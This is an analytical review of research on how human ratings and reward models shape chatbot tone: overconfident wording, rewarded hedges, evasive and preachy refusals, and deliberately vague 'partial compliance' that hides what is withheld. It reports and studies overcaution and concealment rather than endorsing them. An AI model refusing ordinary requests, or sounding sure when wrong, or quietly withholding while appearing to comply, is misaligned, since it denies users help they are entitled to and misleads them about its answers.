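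Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked for the same dislike in four older preference datasets, including ones from OpenAI and Anthropic. Expressions of uncertainty appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. Expressions of certainty, such as "I'm sure", were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% against 2.72%). Raters were slightly biased against expressions of uncertainty, but they did not favor expressions of certainty either. This fits the Arena votes, where "authoritative" was not in users' top three in any of the nine groups.

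If so, training on these ratings would encourage plain statements ("It's Nouakchott") more than claims of certainty ("I'm 100% certain it's Nouakchott"). People take a plain statement as a confident one, so this may not be harmless.

Zhou and colleagues tested how wording affects reliance with a trivia game about obscure capital cities. The 25 participants saw only the opening words of an AI's reply and decided whether to rely on it or look the answer up. They relied on it nearly 90% of the time when it opened with an expression of certainty, and about as often when it opened with a plain statement. When it opened with an expression of doubt, they looked the answer up about 90% of the time. Because participants never saw an answer, the test isolates wording much better than hidden instructions do, but it probably exaggerates the effect, since they had little else to go on.

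In longer versions of the game, participants saw complete answers and learned after each round whether they had chosen well. When the AI made five confident mistakes in the first 20 rounds, participants chose well in only 86% of the later rounds, even though its wording had become a reliable guide to its accuracy. When it had instead worded five correct answers too hesitantly, their success rate recovered to 98%.

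### Hedges and reward models

A reward model can penalize expressions of doubt much more heavily than the raters did. Zhou and colleagues tested a public reward model from OpenAssistant that was trained on the same four datasets. Its average score was 4.03 for plain openings, 0.82 for expressions of certainty and −1.86 for expressions of doubt. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between plain and doubtful openings means the plain one should be preferred over 99% of the time. The raters chose texts with expressions of doubt only 9% less often than plain ones. The comparison is rough because the reward model scored fragments such as "I think it's" with no answer after them.

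Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, used complete answers. They took identical responses, added a high confidence score to one copy and a low score to the other, and found that reward models consistently favoured the high one, even when the response was one that raters had rejected. They proposed two remedies, which they call reward calibration. One trains the reward model on extra pairs, so that it favours high stated confidence on answers raters chose and low stated confidence on answers they rejected. The other leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores during training:

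r = r̂ + 2(r̂ − Δ)(s − 0.5)

Here r̂ is the reward for the answer without its confidence statement, Δ is a running average of recent rewards, and s is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. Suppose the average is 1. If an answer would earn 1.5 without the statement, stating 90% confidence raises the reward to 1.9, while stating 20% lowers it to 1.2. If an answer would earn 0.5, stating 90% confidence lowers the reward to 0.1, while stating 20% raises it to 0.8. The model therefore earns the most reward by stating high confidence only when its answer is better than usual.

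On a set of common-sense questions, this second remedy reduced Llama 3 8B's calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, from 0.173 to 0.046 without reducing accuracy. Leng and colleagues write that ordinary RLHF makes calibration worse, but their results are mixed. The Llama model's calibration error fell in 9 of 12 comparisons after ordinary RLHF, probably in part because the model got more answers right.

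Both remedies count an answer as good if raters or the reward model favour it, whether or not it is correct. If annotators overlook errors in confident answers, as Hosking and colleagues found, training will encourage the model to state high confidence in some of those wrong answers.

Newer reward models still favour confident wording. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested the OpenAssistant model and four recent ones, including the leader on a standard benchmark. They introduced the same answers with either "The answer is…" or "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is…". A sensible reward model would rank a direct correct answer first, then a hedged correct one, a hedged wrong one and finally a direct wrong one. All five instead favoured direct wrong answers over hedged wrong ones. When only the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at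 picking it fell by an average of 22.6%.

Fein and colleagues could partly repair this without retraining. They averaged the model's internal activity for hedged answers and for direct ones, took the difference as a direction p, and removed that direction from the activity h for each new answer:

h′ = h − (p · h)p

After the change, the reward models tended to favour direct wording on questions they could answer and hedged wording on questions they got wrong. Their average accuracy on a general benchmark stayed at 70.1%. The same method worked less reliably on explicit labels such as "confidence: high". At full strength, it roughly doubled the link between the confidence level a model favoured and its correctness in one model (from 0.18 to 0.39) but reduced it in another (from 0.35 to 0.13). The researchers did not test whether language models trained with the changed reward models would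 hedge better.

### Whether current models still sound too sure

*Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, November 2026) tested five open-weight models on 142 factual questions. Each question had a complete version and a version missing something essential. For example, one incomplete question asked which tribe "this chief" belonged to without naming Geronimo. The models asked for clarification or declined to answer on about a third of the incomplete questions. They answered the rest, and 52% of those answers were wrong.

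Across both versions, 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge. Only 2.1% used emphatic wording such as "definitely". Most of the others were plain statements, which the participants in the trivia game treated as confident. The instruction to answer "accurately and concisely" may have reduced hedging, but many real users also want short answers.

Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, so it is reasonable for a rater who can't check the facts to vote against a hedged answer. The signal is weak, though. Given one right and one wrong answer, a rater going by the wording would pick out the wrong one only about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. If enough raters vote against hedged answers, training removes the hedges, and raters lose the signal that made voting this way reasonable.

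Stronger models vary in how closely their confidence matches their accuracy. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, asked models for a confidence score from 0 to 100 with each answer. On questions about charts, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol had an average confidence of 97.9 and got 97.1% right. Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro had almost the same average confidence, 97.8, but got only 84.3% right. Anthropic's Fable 5 was underconfident, with an average confidence of 89.3 and an accuracy of 97.1%. A model can look well calibrated on an easy test simply because its answers are nearly always right and its confidence is nearly always high. Sánchez reports that on harder questions, which required finding evidence across many documents, models' confidence scores were the same whether their answers were right or wrong.

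A weak model's stated confidence can far exceed its accuracy on a hard test. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), models that got 16–29% of questions right on one difficult benchmark stated confidence 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces inflated confidence scores to a small set of components in the models it examines. These components respond to the model's answer largely regardless of whether it is correct, and adjusting ten of them improved calibration considerably. However, a confidence score differs from a confident tone, and users rarely ask for a score.

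### Making hedges accurate and helping raters check

If a model hedged only when it was wrong, readers could judge its accuracy by its tone. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested this by adding hedges to exactly the turns where an AI partner was mistaken. People's acceptance of the mistaken turns fell from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of the correct ones barely changed. No real system can identify its own mistakes perfectly. When the researchers placed hedges using the system's own estimate of its uncertainty, 69% of them fell on actual mistakes. Acceptance of those mistakes fell less, from 57% to 41%, and the drop was not statistically significant. Acceptance of correct turns that were wrongly hedged fell from 87% to 49%.

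Raters can also get help checking facts, so that they depend less on tone. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) built an AI fact-checker that searches the web, selects quotations, explains its reasoning and gives a verdict. They tested it on 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. Paid raters working alone judged 75.1% of the sentences correctly, and the AI 87.7%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it judged only 60.5% correctly, while the raters' majority vote was right on 71.3%.

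The researchers then gave different groups of raters different parts of the AI's output on these hard sentences. Individual raters without help were right 69.3% of the time. Those who saw only search results and quotations were right 73.3% of the time, a small but statistically significant gain. They did better than raters without help when the AI's verdict, which they were not shown, was correct, and no worse when it was wrong.

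Also showing raters the AI's reasoning and verdict helped more when the AI was right, but when it was wrong, raters were less accurate than they would have been alone. Showing the verdict with a confidence score also led them to trust the AI too much. An assistant meant to keep confident wording from misleading raters can therefore mislead them in the same way if it gives its own confident opinion.

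The best system used the AI's verdict when the AI was confident, and otherwise took a majority vote of raters who had seen evidence from the AI. It was right 91.3% of the time, compared with 89.3% when the raters had no such evidence. But in a later round, the raters had more practice and judged 82.7% of all the sentences correctly without help. The evidence no longer improved their accuracy on the hard sentences, and seeing the AI's full output, with its verdict and confidence, reduced it.

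This is good evidence that raters can get better at finding factual errors. It isn't direct evidence that help removes the effect of a confident tone, because Jain and colleagues didn't vary the tone. Their raters also judged one sentence at a time, and only for accuracy. A rater choosing between two long answers has to decide how much to check and how much any error matters.

Finding an error does little good if it doesn't change the rating, and the Arena votes suggest that small errors barely affect it. Hosking and colleagues found that annotators who had just gone through a list of possible errors gave quality scores that followed those errors more closely than other annotators' scores did. Asking about accuracy first is therefore an easy way to make errors count for more, although it can't help with errors that annotators never notice.

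## Evasive answers and refusals

A chatbot that won't help with a request can refuse flatly, explain why, offer something else, or give a vague answer without saying that it is holding anything back. Readers may find any of these evasive, meaning that the chatbot seems to avoid the question on purpose. Two papers Anthropic published in 2022 describe how training on people's ratings led a chatbot to avoid questions, and how the company later told raters to prefer more open replies.

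### How "I can't answer that" earned high scores

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes early models that gave the same exaggerated responses to anything slightly sensitive, such as recommending therapy or other professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. When asked who the most beautiful person is, a later model apologised and said it was "just an AI assistant with no opinion on subjective matters like beauty".

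The researchers had collected two kinds of comparison from paid crowdworkers. For helpfulness, workers asked for help with ordinary tasks and picked the more helpful and honest of two replies. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour, such as helping to plan a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful reply. The reward model learned to score the less harmful reply higher.

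Workers could therefore choose an evasive reply without liking it. Suppose a worker asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. One reply gives instructions, another says "I can't answer that", and a third explains why this would be wrong and suggests asking the neighbour for a guest password. The instructions are clearly more harmful than either refusal, so both refusals would be preferred to them. But a worker comparing the two refusals may see little difference in harm, and the researchers discarded comparisons in which workers expressed only the weakest preference. The data would then contain plenty of evidence that refusing is better than helping, but very little about whether a thoughtful refusal is better than a bare one.

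A bare refusal is also easier to learn. Bai and colleagues point out that a model only has to recognise a harmful request and reply "I can't answer that" to score well. They wanted a "hostage negotiator", a model that explains why a request is harmful and perhaps tries to talk the person out of it. But workers always continued the conversation from the more harmful reply, so the data didn't show the model how a good negotiation would go.

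The same reward model could also give low scores to replies that declined to answer. In one test, on a question about how US presidential elections work, it scored a detailed explanation with subtle errors much higher than a reply that admitted not knowing and suggested Google. The researchers suggest that reward models trained on both kinds of data may first classify the request and then score the reply accordingly. If so, a chatbot becomes evasive on ordinary sensitive questions when training treats them like attacks. The researchers partly solved the problem by including more helpfulness prompts in training.

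### Telling raters to prefer open refusals

Eight months later, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) explained the problem in *Constitutional AI*: "evasiveness was rewarded as a response to harmful inputs by our crowdworkers". The two papers describe the old instructions slightly differently. The main text of *Constitutional AI* says that workers chose the more harmless reply, while a footnote agrees with the first paper that they chose the more harmful one. Either way, workers were told to compare replies on harm, not on whether the replies dealt openly with the request.

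*Constitutional AI* replaced human comparisons of harmlessness with comparisons by an AI. First, a model replied to harmful prompts, criticised each reply according to a written principle and rewrote it. The researchers trained a new model on the rewritten replies. An AI judge then compared pairs of the new model's replies, using principles such as choosing the one that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The researchers trained a reward model on 182,831 of these comparisons and on human comparisons of helpfulness, then used it for reinforcement learning.

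The researchers reported that the resulting chatbot was "virtually never evasive" and usually explained its objections. With too much training, however, it could become overly harsh or add stock reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

Crowdworkers still judged the finished models, but this time the researchers told them that if two replies were similarly harmless, they should choose the more thoughtful and transparent one over the more evasive one. The researchers turned these choices into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess, where a player with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the time.

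Anthropic had used its older method to train one model only to be helpful and another to be both helpful and harmless. The gap between their harmlessness scores was much smaller than in the first paper. The second model's harmlessness score also fell late in training, which the researchers attribute to its growing evasiveness. Its replies became less harmful as training went on, according to a separate estimate on a scale from 0 to 4, so the workers were probably not marking it down for causing harm.

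This is fairly good evidence that the new instruction mattered, but Anthropic had also improved the underlying models and changed its crowdworkers, from people hired mainly through Upwork and Mechanical Turk to people hired through Surge AI. A controlled test would give the same replies to the same pool of workers, with half the workers receiving each instruction.

The new instruction applied only to these tests. The older method's reward model was still trained on the older comparisons, which the researchers think is why it rewarded evasiveness. In these tests, Anthropic therefore marked one of its models down for evasiveness that training had reinforced.

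The new instruction also required workers to judge which reply was more evasive, something they could ignore before, so they had to read an attitude into the text. Their choices are therefore poor evidence of how much people mind evasiveness when nobody has told them to look for it.

### Five ways to respond to a risky request

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, asked people directly how they felt about different refusals, without telling them which kind to prefer. They compared five strategies:

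- A direct refusal declines without elaboration ("I can't answer that").
- An explanation-based refusal declines and gives the reason.
- A redirection declines but offers related information on a safer topic.
- Partial compliance gives general information without specific, usable details, and without saying that it is leaving anything out.
- Full compliance answers the question completely.

In the study, 480 participants in the United States each rated eight replies, for a total of 3,840 evaluations. The questions looked harmless, but each came with a motive for the participant to adopt. For example, a participant asking how to make fire without matches might play a camper who wanted to learn survival skills, or a criminal who might need to destroy evidence. Other questions were about how vaccines work and the benefits of a balanced diet.

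For half the participants, the chatbot complied with benign requests and refused malicious ones, and for the other half it did the reverse. GPT-4o had written all the replies in advance. Each participant saw four full answers and one refusal of each kind, and rated every reply on several seven-point scales right after reading it.

The table gives the average change relative to full compliance, which scored 5.52 for satisfaction, 5.35 for transparency and 2.30 for frustration.

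| Strategy | Satisfaction | Transparency | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct refusal | −3.45 | −2.63 | +2.85 |
| Explanation-based refusal | −2.68 | −1.10 | +2.31 |
| Redirection | −2.74 | −1.77 | +2.27 |
| Partial compliance | −1.41 | −0.94 | +1.11 |

Partial compliance had less than half the negative effect of a direct refusal on all three measures. Satisfaction was about 4.1 after partial compliance, just above the middle of the scale, and about 2.1 after a direct refusal.

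Participants liked full compliance best, even when they were playing someone with a malicious motive. The chatbot's strategy explained about 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate they found a reply, while their assigned motive explained less than 0.1%.

The regression coefficients in Zheng and colleagues' study show that people with benign motives reacted more negatively to refusals than people with malicious ones did, although the researchers write the opposite. People with benign motives were refused only in the group where the chatbot did the reverse of what it should, so a fair comparison has to include the effect of being in that group. With that effect included, a direct refusal lowered satisfaction by 3.94 points for benign motives and 2.95 for malicious ones, compared with full compliance for the same motive. Partial compliance lowered it by 1.56 and 1.25 points, respectively.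 This makes more sense than the written claim, because someone with an innocent reason for asking has more cause to resent a refusal.

### Why people preferred the least open refusal

Zheng and colleagues define partial compliance as a reply that is "deliberately vague, ambiguous, or incomplete", and write that it creates an "illusion of compliance". They instructed GPT-4o not to state explicitly that it was refusing part of the request. Participants therefore preferred partial compliance, the only kind of refusal that wasn't explicit.

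They even rated it the most transparent of the four refusals, although the survey question was about how transparent the chatbot seemed "in its decision-making about what to disclose". Its lead over the explanation-based refusal was small and depended on the role participants played. Among those with benign motives, partial compliance lowered the transparency rating by 0.95 points and an explanation-based refusal lowered it by 1.50. Among those with malicious motives, the explanation lowered it slightly less than partial compliance did (0.71 against 0.93). Perhaps an explanation about preventing harm seemed honest to people who were pretending to plan some, but made no sense to those with a harmless purpose, such as lighting a campfire.

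An evasive answer is a case of performed attitude, since it sounds cooperative but leaves out what a cooperative answer would include. A camper who reads that fire "can be produced through friction under suitable conditions" may conclude that the chatbot knows nothing more, or that there is nothing more to know. After an open refusal, the camper would at least know to look elsewhere.

Partial compliance is defensible partly because general information can be useful, and for many questions it is all the person needs. Someone who asks how to gather a person's family history can start with a general description of public records and interviews with relatives. Zheng and colleagues also cite politeness research in which people use similar tactics when an open refusal would strain a relationship. A friend who says "I've got a lot on this weekend" instead of "I don't want to help you move" is being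 considerate, and both people usually understand what it means. A vague reply also avoids suggesting that an innocent user has bad intentions.

The comparison with a friend only partly works, because polite vagueness depends on the listener recognising it, and a chatbot's user may not. Participants noticed some of the shortfall. When asked how far the chatbot had complied, they rated partial compliance 1.34 points below full compliance, and direct refusal 4.18 points below it.

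It is also possible that participants liked the information and didn't care about the concealment. Unlike redirection, partial compliance addresses the question itself and doesn't disclose that anything is being withheld, and the study can't separate the effects of these two differences. That would require a sixth strategy that gives the same general information and then adds something like "I've left out the specifics because they could help someone break in." If participants liked this version just as much, developers could have the benefits of partial compliance without the concealment. *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, a 2026 classification of refusals, blurs the distinction by describing the favoured replies in Zheng and colleagues' study as providing safe general information while withholding harmful details, which would fit the open version equally well.

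The role-playing may also have made partial compliance look better than it would in real use. Participants didn't actually need to light a fire or protect a network, so a vague answer had no consequences for them. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't confirm whether participants stayed in their roles. The questions also all looked harmless, so the study mostly shows how people react when a chatbot refuses requests like explaining vaccines or a balanced diet. People might be more patient with a firm refusal of a plainly dangerous request.

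The survey measured satisfaction, frustration, transparency, helpfulness, ethical appropriateness and several other reactions, but not whether participants thought the chatbot was hiding something, protecting its maker or suspecting them of a crime. The closest question was whether they felt "bothered, hurt, or distressed" by how the chatbot had handled the request. A direct refusal raised this rating by 1.58 points and partial compliance by only 0.26. Someone can feel hurt by a refusal without attributing a particular motive to it, so the study shows that the wording changed the ratings but does not show what attitude people read into it.

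### When listeners miss a dodged question

In four experiments on political debates, Rogers and Norton (2011, *The Artful Dodger*) found that people can also fail to notice evasion altogether. In the first, 333 people watched one of two versions of a four-minute mock debate. The moderator asked a speaker about health care in one version and illegal drug use in the other, and he gave the same answer about universal health care in both. Afterwards, viewers picked the question he had been asked from four options.

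| What viewers were told to attend to | Correct after he answered the question | Correct after he dodged it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 88% | 39% |
| Whether they liked the speakers | 78% | 25% |
| Whether the speakers answered the questions | not given separately | 69% |

When a speaker dodged, viewers who were thinking about whether they liked the speakers did no better than chance (25%) at identifying the question he had been asked. Across all three groups, 40% of those who heard the dodge believed that he had been asked about health care. The mismatch was easy to spot on paper, as 94% of other people who read the answer identified health care as the question it fitted.

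Rogers and Norton explain this through Grice's idea that listeners assume a speaker is cooperating. Listeners also have limited attention, and they tend to use it to form an impression of the speaker. In another experiment, listeners liked a speaker who fluently answered a similar question more than one who stumbled through an answer to the question asked. They noticed dodges more often when the question stayed visible during the answer, or when the answer was about a very different topic, such as health care instead of the War on Terror. When the researchers guided listeners to detect dodges, the listeners also rated the speakers more negatively.

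Chatbot users normally have their question on the screen, so they should catch a change of subject more easily than these viewers did. Seeing the question is unlikely to help them much with partial compliance, though, because a partial answer stays on the subject. They can notice what is missing only if they know what a complete answer would contain.

Telling viewers what to look for raised detection from 39% to 69%, even though the answer was the same. This makes it more plausible that Anthropic's new instruction, and not just its new crowdworkers, changed the ratings. Asking raters to list what a reply leaves out before they score it might similarly help them notice partial compliance.

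### How reward models score the same strategies

Zheng and colleagues also had five widely used reward models, and GPT-4o acting as a judge, score all five strategies. They used the study's 45 harmless-looking questions and 440 questions from CASE-Bench that look harmful but can be harmless in context. Partial compliance often ranked lowest among the refusals on both sets. Several models gave direct refusals the top score when the request came with a malicious motive. The researchers also tested nine chatbots, which rarely used partial compliance, and suggest that reward models help explain why.

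The reward models also disagreed with one another. On CASE-Bench, two ranked full compliance first whatever the motive, while others ranked it lower. On the harmless-looking questions, a malicious motive shifted the models' preference from full or partial compliance to direct and explanation-based refusals, but the human participants preferred full compliance in both roles.

Zheng and colleagues treat the difference between reward models and participants over partial compliance as a failure to capture what users want. The difference could also come from how the answers were presented. The raters behind preference data see answers side by side, and a vague answer looks less helpful beside a complete one. Participants in the study never saw two replies to the same question. If they had, they might have liked partial compliance less, and the reward models' low scores would then accurately reflect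 their raters' preferences.

A low score for partial compliance isn't necessarily bad, either. It would be welcome if the reward models had learned to penalise concealment, but they might instead be penalising the reply for answering a risky question at all, or for giving too little detail. A single score can't show which. Repeating the same test with an added sentence that admits the omission would help here too. A reward model that rewards openness should score the new version higher, while one that favours a smooth, complete-sounding answer might score it lower.

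### Refusing on principle and refusing for lack of ability

Chatbots also decline when they lack the means to help, and users penalize these refusals much less than ethical ones. In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) analysed 49,938 votes in which Arena users compared two answers to the same prompt. Pasch labelled 3,500 answers by hand, then trained a classifier to sort answers into ethical refusals, technical refusals (for example, because the chatbot had no access to current prices), answers that helped but included an ethical or technical disclaimer, and normal answers. The classifier matched the hand labels 88% of the time on answers it hadn't seen.

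| Type of answer | Won | Lost | Tied | Won against a normal answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 36% | 33% | 31% | not given |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |

The difference remained after Pasch adjusted for which models were competing, how long the answers were and how closely they matched the prompt. With these adjustments, the win rate was 37 percentage points lower for ethical refusals than for normal answers, and 21 points lower for technical refusals.

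Pasch suggests that users may read an ethical refusal as a judgment of their intentions, and a technical one as a statement of what the chatbot can't do. This would be a clear case of users voting on an attitude they attribute to the chatbot, and the lecturing tone of some refusals could strengthen that impression. But users did not say why they voted as they did, and the results for disclaimers are evidence against this explanation. After the same adjustments, answers that raised an ethical concern and then attempted the task had a win rate 7 points below that of normal answers, compared with 10 points below for answers with technical disclaimers. If users mainly objected to a chatbot raising ethics, the ethical disclaimers should have done worse than the technical ones.

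Some of Pasch's ethical refusals didn't mention ethics. In one example, a request to hack a computer gets the reply "I'm sorry, I cannot help with that request." The reply gives no reason, so a user who takes it as a moral judgement must infer that from the request.

A simpler explanation is that users compare the two kinds of refusal with different kinds of answers. If one model says it can't look up today's gold price, the other probably can't either, and may give a wrong or outdated figure. If one model refuses to write a rude joke, the other may well write it. On this account, users vote for the model that did what they asked, whatever attitude they read into the refusal.

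Users were somewhat more forgiving of refusals when a request was clearly risky. Ethical refusals won 11% of the time when OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged the prompt, compared with 7% when it hadn't. About 70% of ethical refusals were responses to unflagged prompts, including jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Ethical refusals also won more often when they were longer or stayed closer to the user's topic. Longer refusals may contain reasons or alternatives, so the result for length broadly agrees with Zheng and colleagues' finding that direct refusals are the least popular.

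A better test of the ethical explanation would compare pairs of replies that withhold the same information from the same user, one worded "I'm not able to" and the other "I'm not willing to". If users preferred the first, training on their votes could teach a chatbot to present unwillingness as inability. "I can't answer that", which became common in Anthropic's early models, could already mean either unwillingness or inability.

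### Whether users leave after a refusal

A vote records which answer a user preferred, but not whether a refusal would have bothered someone who saw no other answer. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, looked instead at whether people kept talking to a chatbot after it refused. Kireyev notes that Pasch's comparison makes no causal adjustment, and addresses this by using the randomness in chatbots' responses. The same model may refuse a prompt in one conversation and answer a nearly identical one in another, so the difference in what the two users do next is partly the effect of the refusal.

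The quantity that Kireyev estimates is

τ = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | T = 1]

where T = 1 means that the chatbot's first reply was a refusal, Y(1) is whether the user sends another message after the refusal, and Y(0) is whether the same user would have done so after an answer. E stands for the average. For example, if 50 out of 100 refused users carry on and 60 would have carried on after an answer, τ is −10 percentage points. Nobody can observe Y(0) for a user who received a refusal, so Kireyev estimates it from similar prompts that the model answered. This works only if nothing else that affects both refusal and leaving differs between the two sets of conversations. An unusual phrasing that both triggers refusals and comes from determined users would bias the result.

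The method gave reasonably precise results for 13 combinations of a model and a set of conversation logs. In seven, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to continue the conversation. The largest drop was for the original GPT-4 from March 2023, and one of the smallest was for GPT-4o. The other six combinations, which included the only model without any chat training, showed no clear effect.

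Kireyev's results thus support the idea that refusals can put users off, but the effect is less consistent than the Arena votes suggest. An Arena user can simply vote for the other model, whereas a user with a single chatbot may rephrase the request and try again. For GPT-3.5, Kireyev estimated an 8-point increase in users who continued after a refusal, but the estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Kireyev attributes the increase to persistent users who retried requests the model had refused. A developer who treated continued conversation as a sign of satisfaction would count these users as happy with the refusal.

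Kireyev groups all refusals together, so the results don't show whether users leave because a refusal seems evasive or because they didn't get what they wanted. The results also cover only the chatbot's first reply. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) suggests that users may take an occasional refusal as caution but repeated ones as a sign of incompetence. If so, a user could read a different attitude into the same sentence the fifth time it appears, and a rater who sees it only once would miss this.

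## Preachy and condescending answers

Anthropic's crowdworkers had to judge whether a reply dodged a question, while contractors on a Google project judged what a reply assumed about the person asking. The contractors' guidelines concerned preachiness, which means seeming to lecture or judge users, or to assume that they mean harm.

### Google's guidelines for contractors

*Is your chatbot judging you?* (2025), a Business Insider article by Effie Webb and Shubhangi Goel, describes leaked training documents for freelancers who work on chatbots through the contracting platforms Alignerr and Scale AI's Outlier. In projects for Google, Meta and others, freelancers flagged preachy answers and sometimes rewrote them.

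Business Insider found guidelines on preachiness in five sets of project documents. Those for a Google project codenamed Mint used "preach" 123 times. They defined an answer as preachy if it "assumes negative user intent", judges the user, nudges the user to change their point of view, or promotes an opinion nobody asked for. Contractors rated answers on a scale, and the lowest score was for answers that were very preachy or judgemental or assumed bad intent. The guidelines' examples of preachy wording included "It is important to remember…", "I urge you to…" and long explanations of why the chatbot can't answer.

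A rater can see whether an answer urges the user to do something, but usually has to guess whether it implies that the user has bad intentions. If someone asks how to pick a lock and the answer opens with "Only do this on locks you own", one rater may take this as an accusation and another as a routine legal notice.

In one of Mint's sample prompts, a user asks whether it is worse to be homeless or to get the wrong sandwich. The guidelines flagged a reply that called this "not an appropriate comparison". The reply scolds a user who was probably joking or testing the chatbot. It also fails to say that being homeless is worse, so a contractor who didn't notice the scolding would still have a reason to mark it down. A reply such as "Being homeless is far worse, and you shouldn't joke about it" would better test how contractors react to preachiness, because it answers the question and still scolds.

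The list of phrases makes the contractors' job easier, but they can spot a phrase without perceiving any attitude in it. For example, "It is important to remember to unplug the toaster first" isn't judgemental. A reward model trained on such scores could penalise the phrase but not answers that are judgemental towards the user in other words.

Google's contractors, like Anthropic's crowdworkers, had instructions to look for an attitude, so their scores don't show how much they would have minded it without that prompting. The documents also don't show what Google did with the scores. A developer can train a model to imitate the rewritten answers without using a reward model.

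### From GPT-5.2 Instant to GPT-5.3 Instant

OpenAI tried to fix a similar problem in March 2026, when it updated ChatGPT's most-used model from GPT-5.2 Instant to GPT-5.3 Instant. OpenAI wrote in *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) that users had found the older model overly cautious or preachy, especially on sensitive topics, and that it could also sound overbearing or make "unwarranted assumptions about user intent or emotions". OpenAI said that the new model would moralise less before answering and use fewer phrases like "Stop. Take a breath." Telling people to take a breath implies that they are upset, which is irritating if they are not.

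The announcement includes both models' answers to the same prompts. In one prompt, the user asks for help with trajectory calculations for "a really long-distance archery scenario". GPT-5.2 Instant agrees to help but declines to help hit a real target at long range, because this could make a weapon more effective. It offers formulas, calculations with made-up numbers, or help with a story, and asks whether the user has real archery in mind.

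GPT-5.3 Instant's reply instead includes an offer to work out the launch angle and impact velocity if the user provides the bow's draw weight, the arrow's mass and the distance to the target. It also gives a calculated range of about 845 metres for an arrow shot at 91 metres per second without air resistance, and a typical range of 200 to 350 metres for real arrows.

The newer model agrees to calculate a shot at a real target, which GPT-5.2 Instant never does. OpenAI nevertheless describes the difference as one of directness, writing that GPT-5.2 Instant "eventually answers the question" after a long preamble. A user who prefers the newer model's answer may be glad to skip the lecture or may just want the calculations. To test the tone alone, OpenAI would have to compare GPT-5.2 Instant's answer with one that refused the same calculations in a single neutral sentence.

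The other example is closer to a change of wording. When a user asks why they can't find love in San Francisco, GPT-5.2 Instant's answer begins, "First of all — you're not broken, and it's not just you." OpenAI calls this unnecessary and unhelpful, and says GPT-5.3 Instant goes straight to the answer. But the first sentence of the new answer is that many people struggle with dating there, and that "it's not usually because there's something wrong with them". Later come "You might not be the problem" and "Not a personal failure." This reassurance is less direct, but it still addresses a fear the user hasn't expressed.

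GPT-5.3 Instant's answer also describes the user as someone who tends to want authenticity and depth and is moving to New York soon. Neither detail is in the question. They may have come from earlier conversations, but OpenAI doesn't say. Someone who disliked the old answer for making assumptions about their feelings could dislike the new one for the same reason.

### What OpenAI did with the feedback

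OpenAI writes that GPT-5.3 Instant "directly reflects user feedback", but doesn't specify what kind of feedback or how the company used it. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI makes ChatGPT feel less ‘cringe’ with GPT-5.3 Instant update* (2026) mentions a growing number of users who had complained that earlier versions sounded stiff and overbearing. OpenAI staff could have read such complaints and rewritten the model's instructions, or a reward model could have learned from users' votes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) lists information from users, human trainers and researchers among the training data, but the company doesn't link any of it to tone.

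A developer can also change a chatbot's tone without training it on ratings. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational in January 2026 by updating its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. In February, another update made the model's tone "more measured and grounded". On 16 March, less than two weeks after releasing GPT-5.3 Instant, OpenAI reduced its use of teasers such as "If you want…", a phrase that appears near the end of the new model's answer about dating. OpenAI doesn't say in the notes how it made the last two changes.

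We know that users complained about an attitude and that OpenAI responded, but not whether anyone's ratings led GPT-5.2 Instant to write this way or GPT-5.3 Instant to stop.

### How well people agree about condescension

Guidelines like Mint's work only if contractors mostly agree on which answers are condescending. Researchers often measure agreement with a statistic called kappa:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

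Here P_o is the share of texts on which annotators agree, and P_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

In *TalkDown*, Wang and Potts (2019) collected Reddit exchanges in which a user replied to a comment by quoting part of it and using a word related to condescension. Crowdworkers labelled these exchanges as condescending or not. Among those who had passed two training questions, agreement (kappa) was 0.59. Two in-house annotators had reached 0.73 on a trial set of 200 examples.

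Contractors rating a chatbot's answers would probably agree less about which ones are condescending, because they have no reply to guide them. The annotators could see the reply to each comment, which had often already called the comment condescending, and their main task was to weed out replies that weren't really making that accusation.

For Pérez-Almendros, Espinosa-Anke and Schockaert (2020), in *Don't Patronize Me!*, two main annotators labelled more than 10,000 paragraphs from news stories about groups such as refugees and homeless people. They marked each as condescending, borderline or not condescending. They agreed on 86% of the paragraphs, but kappa was only 0.41. Most of the paragraphs were not condescending, so the annotators would have agreed on about 77% by chance:

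(0.863 − 0.768) / (1 − 0.768) ≈ 0.41

When the researchers left out every paragraph that either annotator had called borderline, kappa rose to 0.61. Even so, there were 590 paragraphs that one annotator found clearly condescending and the other found clearly not. That is a lot of disagreement, given that the final dataset contains only 995 condescending paragraphs.

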